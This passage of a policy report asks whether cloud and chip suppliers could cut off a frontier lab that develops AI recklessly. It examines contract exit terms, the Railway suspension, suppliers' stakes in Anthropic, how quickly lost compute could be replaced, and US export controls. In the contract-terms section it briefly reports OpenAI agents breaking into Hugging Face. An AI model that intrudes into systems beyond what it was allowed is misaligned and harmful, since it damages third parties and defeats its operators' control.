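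National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, an exporter should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners, and must settle any doubts before it ships. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Parties to certain existing arrangements have 90 days to obtain a licence.

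The government has adopted a compute threshold, ownership checks and record-keeping for purposes other than lab safety. The controls depend on who owns the customer and where it is based, so an American lab renting from an American cloud would pass however carelessly it trained its models. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the existing powers would not apply to risks from models developed within the United States, and the November rule does not change that. The rule may still help indirectly, because providers that have to renegotiate contracts to learn who uses their chips could ask for safety information at the same time.

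### Would reckless training break the provider's rules?

A provider acting alone has to rely on its contract terms. Amazon and Microsoft have invoked broad bans on harmful use, and Amazon also has the right to suspend a customer that poses a security risk to others. These terms fit some kinds of reckless AI development much better than others.

Terms like those in Amazon's agreement with Parler apply most clearly when a lab loses control of a system and the system attacks someone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were clearly a security risk to another company. If they had been running on a cloud with such terms, the provider would have had good grounds to suspend at least the account involved.

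The terms are much harder to apply when a lab trains a powerful model without adequate safety tests but no harm has occurred yet. The provider would have to argue that creating a risk is itself a harmful use. A court might accept that, but the Parler ruling offers little guidance because Parler never denied its breach. A lab that abandons its published safety policy may not have breached its contract with its cloud provider.

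Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add conditions on safe AI development, which also implies that ordinary terms do not clearly cover it. A useful condition would name events that both sides can verify, such as failing to run an agreed test or refusing entry to an outside auditor. But a large lab negotiates its own contract and has little reason to accept a condition that lets its main supplier end the contract.

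### Ways out of the contract

The big cloud contracts are based on minimum-spend commitments, under which the lab must pay an agreed amount whether or not it uses the capacity. This protects the provider if the lab's business shrinks. In return, the provider normally has to keep the capacity available, which makes it hard for the provider to leave too.

A provider can try to end a lab's contract for cause, which means showing that the lab committed a serious breach and did not correct it in the time allowed. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly let the provider terminate only for cause. Termination on notice is simpler, because the provider gives no reason and only has to wait out the notice period. From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to terminate on notice for the capacity it rents to Anthropic.

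A provider that ends a contract for cause and then fails to prove the breach has broken the contract itself. It would usually have to pay the customer enough to leave it as well off as if the contract had been kept. Suppose a lab had three years left on a contract for 100,000 chips and had to pay $1 an hour more for each replacement chip. The extra cost would be 100,000 × 8,760 hours × 3 years × $1, or about $2.6 billion. The lab might also claim lost profits if it missed a model launch. Contracts often cap or exclude such claims, so the amount owed would depend on the negotiated terms.

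The provider would also be taking this risk on thin evidence. Without access to the lab's files, it would have usage records, press reports and perhaps a former employee's account. It could demand the lab's internal documents once the dispute reached court, but by then it would already have cut the lab off.

### Google's mistaken suspension of Railway

A provider can reverse a temporary suspension made in error, which seems to limit the harm, but an error by Google in May 2026 suggests that reversal can be slow. Railway, which runs software for other developers, kept part of its own system on Google Cloud. On 19 May, Google's automated systems suspended Railway's main account. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension was a mistake and part of an action that affected many accounts, and Google did not contact the customers beforehand.

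Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC. Its engineers identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19, contacted their account manager at Google and had access to the account again at 22:29. But the outage lasted about eight hours, because Google had restored the account without restarting what ran in it, and storage, networking and computers each had to be recovered separately. The last storage disks came back at 23:54, traffic flowed again at 01:38, and customers could not open Railway's dashboard until 02:55.

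The damage also spread beyond Google. Railway's software on its own machines and on those it rented from Amazon kept running. However, the directory that Railway's network used to find each customer's software was on Google's servers. When the stored copies of that directory expired, the network could no longer direct visitors to software that was still working. A lab that rents from several clouds could have the same weakness if one of them hosts something that all the others depend on.

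Railway's 3 million users could not even retrieve their backups during the outage, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). One customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, and Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, announced that Google would become only a backup supplier. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ reported on it, so most of the detail comes from Railway, which had an interest in blaming Google. However, Khanduri and De Arkland accepted responsibility for a design that let one supplier take down the whole platform.

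Google's help pages describe a more careful procedure, in which Google emails a warning, explains how to fix the problem, accepts an appeal and suspends the project if the customer does not respond in time. Another customer besides Railway has reported something different. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025) describes how Google suspended SSLMate, a small company that handles website security certificates, three times without notice.

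Railway's suspension is a poor guide to how often a provider would suspend a frontier lab by mistake, since a provider would surely not leave that decision to an automated filter. It is more useful for judging the damage such a mistake would do. The lab would have to restart thousands of machines and resume training from its last saved copy of the model, and the businesses that use its models would lose service in the meantime. A mistake of judgement could also take longer to correct than Google's mistake did, since the provider would first have to accept that it had misjudged the lab.

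### How far suppliers profit from the labs

Anthropic's suppliers gain from its growth by renting it compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own customers and pass on the payment minus a fee. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that is about $7.8 billion. Over the same period, Anthropic's fees to sales partners, which include the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received nearly all of this increase, they kept roughly a third of what their customers paid for Claude.

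Amazon and Google are also part-owners of Anthropic, with stakes of about 9% and at least 6.6% respectively. Amazon also holds loan notes that could convert into shares equivalent to a further 11%, though it has agreed to a 12% limit that it can waive. If a cut-off took $100 billion off Anthropic's market value, Amazon would lose about $9 billion and Google at least $6.6 billion, in addition to lost rent and fees.

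SpaceX's most visible interest is the rent, about $37 billion a year at the rate Anthropic expects to pay. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it could offset part of the lost rent by using the chips itself or renting them to someone else.

The amounts matter less if the provider can stop only the dangerous work. Amazon could in principle refuse chips for a new training run while still running and selling the existing Claude models, which would preserve most of its fees. But Anthropic could respond by moving its own chips from serving users to training, and Amazon might not be able to tell.

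Heim and colleagues' main worry about reporting was this closeness. A provider with a large stake in a lab profits from the lab's rapid progress, so both companies have a reason to give regulators false reports. They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs in January 2024, but its concern was competition.

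Ownership gives a supplier some reason to want caution, because a disaster caused by Claude would hurt Amazon's investment too. An owner would probably begin with private pressure. It could also withhold future investment, which is a smaller step than withholding chips. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon may invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, subject to conditions, and Google a further $20 billion tied to performance targets. Either company could ask for safety conditions in its next deal, although performance targets are more likely to reward speed.

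### Safety as a pretext

The same clouds would also gain from a weaker Anthropic, because they build models that compete with Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and might favour their own models. A cloud that dropped the company could damage Anthropic's research and sales at once, and Anthropic says moving the work elsewhere would be costly and slow. If everyone accepted a supplier's word that it had acted for safety, a cloud losing the race could cut off a competitor and give the same explanation.

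Outsiders would have more reason to believe a provider acted in good faith if it had published its safety conditions before the dispute, applied them to its own lab, and let someone independent examine the evidence. They would have less reason if the freed chips went straight to its own models. SpaceX would have the hardest time convincing them, because it owns Grok and has the easiest exit from its contract with Anthropic.

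If several clouds acted together, it would be harder to accuse any one of them of trying to hurt a rival, and the lab would have fewer places to go. But acting together would raise antitrust problems. Parler's antitrust claim failed partly because it had no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had agreed on anything. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to drop Anthropic, Anthropic could point to an agreement among its competitors, and they would have to defend it in court. Egan and Heim saw a milder form of this problem in their own scheme, because even sharing information to catch customers who split their work among providers could break antitrust law. They asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may tell one another.

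## How quickly could a frontier lab replace a cloud provider that left?

Anthropic could replace a small supplier within a month or two if another company had suitable idle chips. Replacing Google or Amazon would probably take a year or more, because hardly any company has that much spare capacity and Anthropic's large orders have taken about that long to arrive. In the meantime, it could keep training its next model by serving fewer users, though judging by its accounts, this would free up at most about a third of its compute.

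### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes its main compute contracts. The table follows Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), except that Google's figure comes from an amended filing of 2 November, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Trainium is Amazon's AI chip, TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's, and Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds.

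| Supplier | Chips | Committed spending | Term | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | Neither side, except after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |
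| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, after an uncorrected serious breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic, after an uncorrected serious breach or for capacity that never arrives |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Anthropic, in a few cases such as missed delivery targets |
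| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side for $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure its building in time; otherwise Anthropic, after a breach or missed delivery |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First chips in 2027 | Anthropic, after an uncorrected serious breach |

Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, due by 2045. The seven suppliers with stated sums account for about $644 billion of that. The remainder may include deals such as a $10 billion one with Volta Infra Holdings for a data centre in Norway and a reported $50 billion one with the cloud company Fluidstack. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* mentions both. According to Infobae, about $213.8 billion of the total is not firm, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such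 as financing, buildings and regulatory approval.

Most of the exit rights in the table belong to Anthropic, and its suppliers' rights may differ. For Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Tom's Hardware gives only the terms on which Anthropic may leave. Those suppliers could have broader exit rights than Anthropic's, for instance if their general rules on misuse also apply to these contracts.

The terms are clearer for Broadcom, the largest name on the list. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that neither party can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. The chips' owner therefore cannot take them back over objections to how Anthropic trains its models, unless the lease somehow counts that training as a default. Anthropic plans to get more of its compute this way through a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the computing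 equipment and other companies provide the land, the power and the daily running of a data centre. It aims to rely less on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). No cloud company could shut such a site, though a landlord or a power company still could.

In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if someone "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" the compute it gets from others. In the amended version, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes, Anthropic added that a shortage of compute could leave it unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately, and that it competes for compute with some of the world's richest technology companies. The big clouds could also favour their own AI products, as NDTV Profit noted. They could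 do this without ending any contract, by giving their own teams the newest chips first.

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. None of these passages estimates how likely a withdrawal is or how long Anthropic would need to recover from one.

### Why the committed sums are a poor guide to today's capacity

The table shows what Anthropic has promised to buy, much of which does not exist yet. Microsoft's minimum began only in November 2026. AMD's first chips and most of Broadcom's capacity arrive in 2027. Of the $895.4 billion, only $69.8 billion, or less than 8%, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.

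A provider's share of a lab's total commitments can be a misleading guide to its share of current spending. SpaceX's contracts make up about 13% of Anthropic's commitments. But the original May contract alone set a rent of $1.25 billion a month after a lower rate in May and June, or $3.75 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs that quarter were $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). On those figures, SpaceX received more than a third of that spending. Its share of the chips was probably smaller, since capacity on short contracts costs more.

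Electric power gives another rough measure, because AI chips of similar generations use similar amounts of power for the same work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* cited two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans, who said it expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reported that in October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, which would bring more than one gigawatt into service by the end of 2026. If those chips arrived on time, they would make up nearly 30% of the total. Colossus 1, the first data centre that SpaceX rented to Anthropic, draws about 300 megawatts, which is less than a tenth of the total. Anthropic would need more than three sites of that size to replace the Google capacity.

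Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic gives no breakdown of its capacity by chip or by power, so these shares are estimates. They would also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027, and most of the growth will come from chips it has already ordered. A lab with that much on order can use some of the new capacity to replace what a departing supplier provided, without signing a new contract.

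### OpenAI, and the developers that own their machines

OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so the public has no comparable list of its contracts. The best evidence comes from its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have paid for things other than chips. Even so, OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, and losing it would have hurt OpenAI more than losing SpaceX would hurt Anthropic now.

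OpenAI has been trying to change this. It plans to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres, with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The protection Stargate would give OpenAI depends on who ends up owning the buildings and chips. If Oracle owns them and rents them out, OpenAI would have another supplier that could leave.

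Like Google, Meta, which makes the Muse models, and SpaceX own most of their compute and don't depend on a cloud company. They build and run their own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft can do the same for the models they develop. The Indian Express says these companies can do this because they have the funds and credit history to buy chips and build, while younger firms like Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others.

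Even Google rents some outside capacity, paying SpaceX about $920 million a month, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Losing that capacity would inconvenience Google, but it could move the work to its own machines.

### Why a chatbot restarts sooner than a training run

After the United States blacklisted the neocloud Megaspeed in November 2026, The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* (2026) described how a sudden loss of service would affect two imaginary customers. One is an online shop whose chatbot answers questions about orders. If the shop already runs a small copy of the chatbot with another provider, it can restore service within minutes, a figure from Amazon's disaster recovery guide. The copy answers some customers while the shop adds capacity. Without a copy, the shop has to set up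 the chatbot again, restore its order data and test it.

If a customer's model training run stops on day six and the last usable save dates from day four, the team has to repeat two days of work. Moving the training data to a new provider can take hours or days. The customer may then have to wait for free servers, because a provider may let customers request more chips than a given site has available.

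A lab could replace the chips that serve its users more easily than the chips that train its models. A model answers each request separately, so half the chips can serve about half the users, and the chips can be in several places. The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so the lab usually needs them in one place with very fast connections. Ten providers with 5,000 spare chips each could keep a chatbot running, but they would be little use for resuming a training run that needs 50,000 chips.

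The examples are hypothetical, and The Independent Singapore did not report how long any real Megaspeed customer took to switch providers. Anthropic's situation also differs from the shop's. It already runs Claude on several clouds, so it has working copies, but it has been short of compute for most of the year. If one cloud left, the others would have few idle chips to take over the work.

### Finding capacity and signing for it

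A lab that loses a supplier first has to find chips nobody else is using. Four of Anthropic's deals show how much the time needed can vary.

| Deal | Agreed | Capacity available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | May 2026 | Built up over May and June 2026 | Less than two months |
| Google, up to one million TPUs | October 2025 | More than one gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Up to 14 months |
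| Google and Broadcom, several gigawatts of TPUs | April 2026 | From 2027 | At least nine months |
| Nscale, 460 megawatts in West Virginia | August 2026 | Late 2027 | More than a year |

Google Cloud (2026) gives the terms of the April deal, and HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) describes the SpaceX timetable. SpaceX was quick because it had already built Colossus 1 and could spare it, while Nscale will be slow because its site is unfinished and the chips had not shipped when Anthropic signed. A cut-off lab would want more deals like SpaceX's, but few companies have hundreds of thousands of idle chips.

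These gaps probably overstate how long an emergency replacement would take. Anthropic ordered the slow capacity to cover future growth and had no reason to insist on immediate delivery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reported that it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded what it had booked in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of compute on short commitments, equal to half of its compute and infrastructure costs for that quarter. So a rich lab could obtain a lot of compute at short notice even in a tight market. Some of the $5 billion may have gone to SpaceX, whose contracts have short fixed periods, in which case other sellers supplied less than the full amount.

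Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity than under its long contracts, which helped turn a quarterly operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. According to The Indian Express, it signed dozens of contracts with data-centre start-ups, former cryptocurrency miners and others. It also explored converting old coal plants and considered deals for tiny amounts of capacity that might add up. Such small amounts are more useful for serving additional users than for resuming a training run.

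A lab that signs a replacement contract may still have to wait for computing capacity because the new provider lacks a building, like Lambda, or financing. Anthropic has signed $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on such conditions. On 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to fund a new company that will buy equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Lenders might be more cautious with a lab that a major cloud had just dropped for recklessness.

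Anthropic could pay for a good deal of replacement capacity if a cloud provider left. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. It would presumably also stop paying the provider that left.

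But suppliers also provide some of Anthropic's funding. Mint's *Explained* reported that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in instalments that depend on reaching set amounts of computing capacity. If Amazon left, Anthropic would probably lose that loan along with Amazon's chips.

### Moving the work to different machines

Copying files is the easiest part of the move. A saved training run is larger than the finished model because it also includes running averages for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, it might take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes in all. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would copy that in about 16 minutes, and 1,000 terabytes of training data in about 22 hours. A lab with 90 days' notice could copy everything before the old provider switched anything off, and could save the run at the last moment so that it lost no work.

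Adapting the software can be harder. The big suppliers offer different chips, and engineers have to tune a program for each type before it runs efficiently. Anthropic has an advantage because it already trains Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across those chips and AMD's, and says the software has reduced its dependence on any one supplier.

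That software makes it easier to start new work on other chips, but moving a half-finished training run is harder. Engineers would have to divide the model differently among the new machines, then check that it kept learning as before. They would also have to find and remove faulty machines, which are common in a newly assembled cluster of tens of thousands of chips. The reports on Anthropic's filing give no figure for how long such a switch would take. A lab might decide it was quicker to move its other work and leave the run in place until the notice period ended.

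According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA said that TPUs serve a narrower group of users than Nvidia's chips, so an owner would have more trouble leasing them to someone else. A lab that lost Google's TPUs would find few other places to rent them. It would probably have to turn to Nvidia's chips, which many more companies rent out. Even those were scarce in May 2026, when the market research firm IDC (2026) judged that the wider market for Nvidia capacity did not fully meet the largest labs' needs.

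Some free capacity is unsuitable for training. Colossus 1 contains several types of Nvidia chip, and Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* that this made it too inefficient for training Grok. In a training run, all the chips tend to run at the pace of the slowest, but mixing types matters little when each chip answers requests on its own. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to raise usage limits for its paying users.

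A lab that lost training chips therefore wouldn't have to find new ones. It could move the training run to the best machines it still had and serve its users on whatever second-rate capacity it found.

### Keeping the training run and turning users away

A lab that cannot find new chips in time can protect training by cutting back its service to users. Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic divided its $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026.

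| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Suppose a departing supplier takes away a share *L* of Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic wants to keep all its training and research going. Serving users takes up at most 34% of the total, so the company has to cut its service by at least

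*L* ÷ 0.34

If Anthropic lost 10% of its compute, it would have to cut service by about 30%, mostly by ending free access. A 20% loss would require a cut of about 59%, and paying customers would lose a great deal. A 34% loss would end service entirely, and any larger loss would also reduce training and research. If Google supplies 30% of Anthropic's capacity, as estimated from power figures, losing Google would force an 88% cut in service.

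The calculation assumes every dollar buys the same amount of usable compute, although chips differ in price and some are poorly suited to training. Its figures also predate the full effect of the SpaceX deal. Anthropic gave most of that new capacity to its users, so serving them may have taken a larger share by autumn.

Anthropic would give up a lot of income by doing this, because each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. Customers who hit the limits might also leave. HotHardware noted that some users moved to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, when Anthropic restricted them in early 2026. Anthropic also had about $10.8 billion of future service under contract in June, Kahn reported, so cutting those customers off could breach their contracts.

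Anthropic's past choices suggest that it would put training first if it lost a cloud provider. According to its prospectus, it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could meet. Yet it devoted at least 66% of its compute spending to training, research and internal use. Part of that spending was probably committed long before the demand appeared, so the split was not entirely a free choice. Once listed, Anthropic will also have shareholders who may prefer immediate revenue.

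A lab could protect one particular training run even after losing much more than a third of its compute. The 66% also covers experiments, smaller models and Anthropic staff's work with Claude, most of which the company could pause for a while. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool. If a supplier withdrew its chips to stop a dangerous run, Claude's users would probably lose service first, then ordinary research would slow down, and the run itself would be affected last.

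### The rental market in late 2026

For most of 2026, a lab that lost a large supplier would have had to find replacement chips during a severe shortage. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in September that finding enough was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". The first sign that the shortage was easing came in late November, when the research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its prices.

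Sen reported that SpaceX cut its hourly price for each Blackwell, a recent Nvidia chip, from about $15 to $15.50 to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also looking for a new customer for about 50,000 older H200 chips because Anthropic did not plan to renew its lease on them. It offered these for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the $6.53 that the price tracker Ornn was recording for actual deals.

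CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the same note, explained that the cuts applied to small clusters on short leases, not to long contracts. The analysis firm New Street Research saw no collapse and thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed that Anthropic would give up the H200s, and Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic wanted to rent much more. CafeF reported that Anthropic would keep the H200s until the middle of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with delivery early in the year.

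Even if the reports are right, 50,000 H200s would replace only a fraction of what Google or Amazon supplies to Anthropic. At Colossus 1's rate of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw roughly 70 megawatts, or 2% of Anthropic's expected capacity for 2026. That might be enough to continue one sizeable training run. Anthropic already rents these chips, so if another supplier dropped it, the simplest response would be to keep renting them.

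The market could loosen further in 2027. SpaceX plans to install more of Nvidia's next chips, which gives it a reason to fill its short leases quickly, and New Street Research expects SpaceX to nearly double its spending on AI processors. New American export rules have also left some data centres in Asia with spare capacity. But Anthropic alone wants another 3.5 gigawatts, and its competitors are growing too. If supply exceeds demand, a lab that loses a cloud provider will find new chips sooner and pay less for them, and the provider will find it harder to rent out the chips it took back.

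## Would withholding chips work where withholding cloud services does not?

A lab that loses a cloud company can look for another, but the other cloud companies mostly buy chips from the same few designers. Those designers rely on one manufacturer. Withholding chips would therefore leave the lab with fewer alternatives. It would also take effect more slowly, because the lab could keep using the chips already installed for it. The closest real test is an American export rule of November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers. Within days, suppliers dropped customers and began offering the same chips to other buyers.

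### Four chip designs and one manufacturer

Anthropic's largest contracts cover four families of AI chip: Nvidia's (the best-selling), AMD's, Amazon's Trainium, and the TPUs that Google designs with Broadcom. If Nvidia withheld its chips from a lab, the lab could switch to the other three after adapting its software, and Anthropic has already done most of that work.

TSMC makes the processors for all four. A lab that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's gets a new designer, and perhaps a new cloud company, but still depends on TSMC's factories. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China that make processors to a similar standard. Each manufacturer's process is different, so a designer that switched to either company would have to rework and test its chip, which usually takes more than a year.

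| Layer | Suppliers | Alternatives after a refusal | Could the supplier single out one lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | The other three designs | Only with the help of the clouds that buy its chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for all four designs | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign | Only if the lab orders its own chip |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The other two, if they have any to spare | No |
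| Lithography | ASML, the only seller of the most advanced machines | None | No |

The companies that are hardest to replace are also the least able to single out one lab. TSMC sells to Nvidia and Broadcom, and it makes the same processor whether Anthropic or OpenAI ends up using it. To cut off Anthropic, TSMC would have to stop supplying those designers, which would cut off nearly every other lab too. A lab that ordered a chip of its own design would be easier to refuse. ASML is even less able to target one lab, because it sells the machines that print the chips. Those machines work for many years, so refusing to sell more would slow the whole industry's growth without reducing current output.

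Even a chip designer's refusal would take time to hurt a lab. Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027. If it received no new chips of any kind that year, it would end 2027 with half the compute it had planned, but no less than it had at the start. It could finish a training run already under way, but might have to postpone the next, larger one. Withholding chips therefore suits a supplier worried about what a lab will build in a year better than one worried about what it is building now.

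### What the November rule requires

The November rule extended US restrictions on chip sales to China, in place since 2022, to rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

Without a licence, a data centre may provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chips' computing power, which is about 750 H100s. The bureau counts linked sites together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the work between them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement also covers capacity rented to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social networks do, is exempt if the supplier reports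 it.

These duties continue after the sale. According to National Law Review, the operator of a foreign data centre must get permission before it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found no exception for data centres run by American companies. That matters for Oracle, which has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If those were H100s, the deal would be more than 130 times the limit.

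Separately, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports.

The rule also applies to chip manufacturers in any country, which need a licence to supply certain advanced chips to a designer that the United States has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for some designers based in Israel, which can't qualify as "authorised" and so must already have been approved. A government can therefore use TSMC to stop a particular designer. It would have more trouble using TSMC to stop a lab that rents Nvidia's chips, because the lab doesn't order from TSMC.

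The bureau's authority to regulate rented computing is uncertain. WilmerHale recalled that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed but the Senate has not, would give the bureau clearer authority. If someone challenges the rule in court, the government can argue that it is controlling hardware, since its rules follow a chip from one owner to the next. A chip company acting alone could rely only on its sales contracts, which normally bind only the buyers who signed them.

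### How suppliers responded

Nvidia reportedly responded by stopping far more trade than the rule forbade. Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to three people cited in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story published by CNA. The three did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

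Sellers of Nvidia's chips also became stricter with cloud companies elsewhere. Two unnamed people told CNBC that sellers had warned neoclouds they could not buy chips if they rented any of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. The rule, though, allows a data centre to serve Chinese customers without a licence up to the limit, and with one above it.

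Suppliers had good reason to be overcautious. When they can't tell which customers are safe, they lose less by refusing all the doubtful ones. If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Suppliers also didn't know how to get a licence. While the 90-day deadline for existing arrangements was running, a cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply".

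Lenders also became cautious. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project and that ByteDance might drop the deal. A frontier lab under a similar order could also lose its lenders, and Anthropic depends on borrowed money for much of its planned capacity.

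The government also put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in the week after the rule took effect, so suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke those rules, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, and Singapore is making its own enquiries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

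The listing limits what Megaspeed can buy but doesn't remove the chips it already has. The more immediate threat to those is eviction by its landlord, DayOne. Suppliers can also lose track of chips after selling them. On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai, which contained restricted Nvidia chips, to a shipment it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Independent Singapore reported that Gigabyte did not know how the servers had reached China and would not say whether the customer was Megaspeed.

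### Where the chips went

Sellers soon began looking for other buyers. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that more chips were for sale because of the rule and that one seller had cited it. Kasanmascheff reports in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that Duhamel and another source described offers of thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The sellers had apparently meant the chips for data centres that would serve Chinese customers.

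Operators with chips already installed looked for new customers. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had capacity to spare and were "trying to broker it into the US". By his company's index, the price of renting a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

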